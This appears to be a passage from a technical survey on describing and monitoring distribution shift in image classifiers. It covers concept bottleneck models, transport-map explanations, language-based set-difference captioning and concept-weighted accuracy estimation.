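A concept predictor is a classifier, so a shift can make it fail. When Wijaya and colleagues added noise to dSprites, the scores indicated that every concept had changed, size and rotation most of all, although noise changes neither the size nor the angle of a shape. The tests had detected a change in the predictor's answers, which had become less reliable. Even on unaltered images, the predictor's accuracy for rotation was only 52%, compared with 87% and 88% for the two positions and 100% for shape and size.

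The list of concepts may also be incomplete. A predictor limited to the shapes in dSprites would have to label a triangle as a square, an ellipse or a heart. An X-ray model whose concepts are all medical findings has no concept for a new scanner, so a change in image sharpness might appear as an increase in cloudy patches. Tests on dSprites and 3dshapes do not reveal this problem, because the program that drew the images supplies the complete list of properties and the correct value of each. The program also varies the properties independently, whereas in a hospital a rise in the share of older patients would change many concepts at once, and the ranking could not show which changed first.

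Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so developers often learn them from a separate collection of images. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that this assumes covariate shift between the two collections, meaning that the images may differ but a given image must show the same concepts in both.

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, measured how bottleneck models hold up under shift. They built theirs on large pretrained networks such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images to place a picture and a text that describes it close together in one feature space. For an image with features φ(x), the class logits are

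W C φ(x) + b

Each row of the matrix C is a direction in feature space that stands for a concept, such as "stripes", and the weights W and bias b turn the concept scores into a class prediction. Such a classifier can fail after a shift in three ways. First, noise or blur can change the concept scores even though the concepts in the image are the same. Second, the concepts themselves can change, as when waterbirds appear on land, and W can then turn the new scores into wrong predictions. Third, C can lack a concept needed to classify the new data, in which case no choice of W works.

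The table gives the accuracy, averaged over classes, of one type of bottleneck model and of an ordinary linear layer on the same network's features. The last column gives the bottleneck model's accuracy after a repair that uses only unlabelled new images.

| Data | Bottleneck, before shift | Bottleneck, after | Linear layer, before | Linear layer, after | Bottleneck, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
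| CIFAR-10, then corrupted images | 93% | 83% | 93% | 84% | 84% |
| Waterbirds | 98% | 32% | 97% | 54% | 61% |
| MetaShift (surroundings change) | 98% | 84% | 97% | 80% | 94% |
| Camelyon17 (other hospitals) | 89% | 90% | 92% | 94% | 91% |

The result on Waterbirds is worse than guessing between its two classes, so the model must have relied heavily on the background. Readable concepts did not prevent this, though someone who read the weights might have noticed it. For a monitor, the first and third failures lead to a wrong explanation, while the second can ruin the classifier's accuracy even when the explanation is correct.

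Correcting concepts by hand is also less dependable after a shift. Some bottleneck models pass extra information along with each concept to improve accuracy. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) found that in two such designs, unfamiliar images pushed this information outside the range seen in training, and it stayed there even after a person had corrected every concept. A design that kept the information within its usual range benefited much more from corrections.

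### Describing a shift as movement

Concept labels are unnecessary when the features already have names, as in a table. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, explain a shift with a transport map, a rule T that moves each source record to a new position so that the moved records together resemble the target data. Comparing averages is the simplest case, where T adds the same amount to every record. Many maps could turn one dataset into another, so the researchers look for one that moves the records as little as possible and is simple enough to read. They minimize

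average of ‖x − T(x)‖² + λ × (distance between the moved records and the target data)

over a set of simple maps. A k-sparse map changes at most k features. A k-cluster map sorts the records into k groups and moves each group by its own fixed amount.

Fewer features or clusters are easier to read but describe the shift less well. The PercentExplained measure expresses this as

PE = 1 − W²(moved source, target) / W²(source, target)

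where W² is the smallest average squared distance that records must move to turn one dataset into the other. Suppose patients' average age rises by 10 years and their average heart rate by 5 beats a minute, and nothing else changes. Then W² is 100 + 25 = 125. A map that moves only age leaves 25, so it explains 80% of the shift. If the hospital had recorded age in months, the same map would explain 99.8%. Kulinski and Inouye warn that badly scaled features can make an explanation misleading.

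"Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts" maps the records of men in the 1994 US census onto those of women. On average, the women were 20% less likely to earn over $50,000 a year. A four-cluster map located the biggest difference among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the share of high earners fell from nearly 100% for men to 38% for women. The paper also compares the words used in online comments about women and about men. Comparing averages gives a list of about 30,000 words. A sparse map that could change each comment differently, but only in the words "man", "men" and "woman", explained 10.8% of the shift. With ten words, it explained 16.8%.

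For photographs, a readable map needs an encoder whose dimensions people can interpret, and Kulinski and Inouye largely leave that to future work. Instead, they trained a network to redraw Camelyon17 tissue slides in the style of each hospital. Comparing the original and redrawn slides made it easy to see that some hospitals stain their slides more darkly than others, but a person still has to put the difference into words. Such a network can fail when the content changes a lot. On photographs of faces, for example, it failed to turn people wearing hats into bald people. Kulinski and Inouye stress that the maps show correlations and probably not causes, and that it is up to the user to check an explanation.

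### Differences in words

Language models can write the description of a shift themselves. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines set difference captioning as the task of finding a description that fits one set of images more often than another. Its system, VisDiff, captions 20 images from each set, prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 to propose differences between the two lists of captions, and repeats this with new samples. CLIP then scores how well every image in both sets matches each proposal, and VisDiff ranks the proposals by how well these scores separate the two sets, measured by AUROC. A t-test removes differences that could be due to chance.

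VisDiff proposes differences from a small sample of images, but ranks them using all the images. When Dunlap and colleagues used it to compare ImageNet with ImageNet-V2, it found differences that came from the images' ages. The OOD scores described earlier barely detect this shift. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) gives the language model a graph that summarizes each whole set instead of a list of captions, and this produced better descriptions in five of six comparisons.

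*Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that applies the same approach to traffic. The researchers cut out single objects, such as a car or a pedestrian, and used newer, openly available models to compare sets of them. The next table combines their results with those of Dunlap and colleagues. A language model scored each answer, giving half a point for a partial match.

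| Image sets | Top description | Best of top five |
|---|---|---|
| General photographs, easy differences | 88% | 99% |
| General photographs, medium | 75% | 86% |
| General photographs, hard | 61% | 80% |
| Traffic objects from web searches | 73% | 88% |
| Traffic objects from driving data, sorted by annotations | 56% | 78% |
| Traffic objects from driving data, sorted by CLIP | 64% | 80% |

One hard difference is between people doing yoga in the mountains and people meditating there. Some of the annotated traffic differences are difficult even for people to spot, such as the difference between a parked car and a stopped car with its driver inside.

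In these tests, nearly every image in a set shows the difference. Shifts in deployment often affect fewer images, so Truetsch and colleagues diluted the sets with similar images that lacked the difference. Accuracy held until about half the images lacked it, then fell rapidly, and no method was reliable when very few images showed it. Sampling explains part of the drop. If 1% of recent images show something new, three samples of 20 images have a 55% chance of containing none, and a single example among 60 is easy to overlook. Ranking candidate properties is also hard, because a property found in 5% of one set and nowhere in the other can give an AUROC of at most about 0.525. Some properties are much rarer than that. In one large driving collection, only 42 of 784,444 vehicle annotations are ambulances.

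A monitor can also report a difference that does not exist. When Truetsch and colleagues mixed two sets of images completely, so that no statistical difference remained, a vision-language model that was given 100 images from each side and both proposed and ranked the differences still reported the original difference 35% of the time. The method with a separate ranking step avoided this error because averaging over all the images cancels such differences out. A language model asked to explain a shift will usually produce some explanation, so it makes sense to run a two-sample test first and to check each description against all the images.

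In a more realistic test, they compared pedestrians in Singapore with pedestrians in Boston. Five of the eight highest-ranked descriptions concerned construction work, such as people wearing work vests, and others mentioned lighter clothing such as T-shirts. Annotations and public statistics supported all eight. Their AUROCs were low, around 0.54 for the last three, so each description is a poor guide to which city a given pedestrian was in. A company planning to move its cars from Boston to Singapore could still use the descriptions to decide what to test, such as how well its software recognizes construction workers, though the researchers did not run that test.

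*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) addresses sparse differences between two image sets by examining every image but captioning very few. It computes CLIP features for all the images and passes them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them as a long list of units, only a few of which are active for any one image. Many units respond to one recognizable thing. *LatentDiff* compares each unit's activity between the two sets and labels the units that changed most with the closest of 20,000 common English words.

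A second branch covers concepts that no unit in the autoencoder represents. It trains a domain classifier on the features, picks the ten most typical images of each set, and has a language model describe how the two groups' captions differ. Rabanser and colleagues similarly used a domain classifier to choose images for an expert to inspect.

Flora and colleagues tested this on pairs such as dogs with and without surfboards, mixed in with ordinary pictures of dogs. The special images made up 5% to 50% of a set. Each method was scored by how similar its description was to the true label in a language model's feature space, where 1 is a perfect match. VisDiff averaged 0.30, the sparse autoencoder 0.55, the second branch 0.47, and the two branches together 0.68. VisDiff did worse on rarer differences, but the autoencoder did not. The comparison took VisDiff 5.4 hours and the autoencoder about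 one hour.

On the million images of ImageNet, split into halves that were each missing a different category, the average similarity was 0.41. Computing the features took ten hours on one processor, and the comparison took a few minutes. The system's wording can be imprecise, as when it answered "armor" for a missing group of protective coverings. In another test it answered "pasture" where the label was "horse", which fairly describes the difference but scored only 0.58. Flora and colleagues add that their tests covered objects, and that style and composition remain an open problem.

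### Tracking a fixed list of words

A weekly monitor may work better with the same list of words each time. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, use CLIP to score every image against a large pool of attributes. They average each attribute's scores over a dataset to form an attribute profile, then subtract one profile from another to describe the shift. Between ordinary ImageNet photographs and a collection of sketches, the scores for "colorless", "gray" and "cartoon" rose most, while those for colour words fell. In ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions, the scores for "cartoon", "painting" and "tattooed" rose. These changes match what the collections contain, and the method needed no labels.

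The word list should come from the images. Language models often supply the concepts for bottleneck models from the class names, so a list might describe strawberries as red, which is wrong for every pencil sketch. Gare and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 59.5% to 15.5% when it had to use such descriptions without the class names. Using images to choose the best five of these descriptions raised accuracy to 19.4%, and using a larger pool of attributes raised it to 23.8%. Even a well-chosen short list leaves out most of what distinguishes 1,000 classes. A general pool also works poorly for specialized images, raising accuracy on plant and animal species with scientific names from 3% to only about 7%.

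Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, identify concepts from the network's internal components. They split CLIP's description of an image into contributions from pairs of one neuron and one attention head (a component that combines information from different parts of the image). Each pair's contribution points in roughly one direction in feature space, so they could match it to a word. For a collection of car photographs sorted by model year, they measured the share of the network's output that came from the five pairs closest to "yellow". Its average correlation with the true share of yellow cars was 0.85, and the equivalent figure for "convertible" was 0.71. One pass through the network gives the contributions of tens of thousands of pairs. The case study covers two concepts whose true frequencies were known, and it includes no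 alarm threshold or false-alarm rate. Many pairs also respond to more than one thing.

### What concepts could add to performance monitoring

None of these descriptions states whether the classifier still works, and a hospital would want to connect the two. A simple way is to measure accuracy separately for each value of a concept on the labelled reference data and then update the mix:

estimated accuracy = Σ_v q(v) a(v)

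Here a(v) is the reference accuracy for images with concept value v, and q(v) is the share of recent images with that value. Gare and colleagues found that CLIP identified 81.0% of ordinary photographs of fruit and vegetables but only 51.3% of those in unusual colours, such as purple lemons. If unusual colours rose from almost none of the images to 20%, the estimated accuracy would be 0.8 × 81.0 + 0.2 × 51.3 = 75.1%. A user who tolerates a loss of five points would consider this 5.9-point drop harmful. In dSprites, a(v) is 100% for every size, so a shift in sizes would not change the estimate and the alarm would count as harmless.

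This is density-ratio reweighting with concepts in place of raw inputs, and it fails in the same way if accuracy within a concept value changes. It also needs a short list of concepts, since dSprites alone has 737,280 combinations of values. The concept tests could help choose which one or two to use, but using them with reweighting is only a proposal. Wijaya and colleagues did not estimate accuracy, and Gare and colleagues tested unusual colours using labelled images they had collected for the purpose.

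Where records already have suitable fields, practitioners can track metrics separately for each segment. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), practitioners in four of seven sessions described doing this for segments such as countries, customer groups or product categories. SHIFT, which searches for subgroups with large losses, does something similar for labeled tabular data. Concepts would extend this approach to image properties that nobody recorded.

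Concepts could also help choose which cases to label. Wijaya and colleagues suggest that data collectors could use the ranking to decide what to look for, but they did not test this. Detecting the earlier fall in accuracy from 70% to 60% took about 170 labels from the affected group. If that group makes up 20% of the images, a random sample would need about 850 labels to include that many, whereas a concept predictor could direct the expert mostly to images from that group.

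The accuracy in each group must then be weighted by that group's share of the inputs. Suppose unusual-coloured fruits make up 20% of the inputs, and an expert labels 50 of them and 50 others. If the classifier got 25 of the first group right and 40 of the second, its estimated overall accuracy is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 80% = 74%, whereas simple counting would give 65%. Mistakes by the concept predictor do not bias this estimate as long as the expert draws cases at random within each group. A purple lemon that the predictor misses is placed in the other group, where it is as likely to be drawn as any other fruit. Mistakes do make the estimate less precise, because they make the two groups more alike. Using concepts to choose which cases to label is therefore safer than using them to estimate accuracy without labels, which has no check on the predictor. The labelled sample would also reveal concept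 drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, which concept tests alone miss, if the drift affects enough of the sampled cases.

The choice of remedy has the most experimental support, though experiments have tested parts of the process separately. Choi and colleagues' repair adjusts the concept directions so that scores again resemble those in the source data, refits the weights from concepts to classes, and adds new concepts. On corrupted images and on Camelyon17, where lighting differs between hospitals, adjusting the directions gave most of the gain and sometimes beat all three steps together. When backgrounds changed, adjusting the directions did little, and refitting the weights alone did as well as the full repair or better. The best repair therefore depends on the kind of shift, but the researchers knew which kind each dataset contained and did not test whether a monitor could identify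 it from an alarm.

The repair can also lower accuracy. It trains the model towards the predictions of two other classifiers built on the same pretrained network, so it helps only when those predictions are better than the model's own. One bottleneck model's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 90% to 85% after the repair, close to the 84% of the better of the two classifiers. Adjusting the concept directions also assumes that class proportions have stayed roughly the same, so it is a poor choice during a disease outbreak.

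Gare and colleagues tested a simpler remedy that uses the description of the shift directly. They added the five attributes that had risen most to CLIP's prompts, replacing the plain class name with phrases such as "a cartoon photo of" the class. This raised accuracy on sketches from 31.6% to 35.3%. Adding only "a photo of" raised it to 33.3%, so about half the gain came from knowing what had changed. On the fruit in unusual colours, prompts with attributes chosen for each class raised accuracy from 51% to 55%, far short of the 81% on ordinary fruit.

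Even a correct description of a shift can leave the right remedy unclear, because the same change can come from the world or from a fault in the data. If "dark image" has become more common, the clinic may be photographing patients in the evening, or its software may be converting the files wrongly. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, reproduce the observed changes on old data with known labels, treating population changes and data faults separately. This lets them estimate the model's current performance and how much performance repairing the data would recover. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two generally improved both estimates. The method requires knowing which mechanism changed, which a list of concepts does not show. The practitioners in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine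 Learning Systems* found shifts easy to detect but struggled to tell technical failures from harmless changes. They usually asked a colleague who knew the business.
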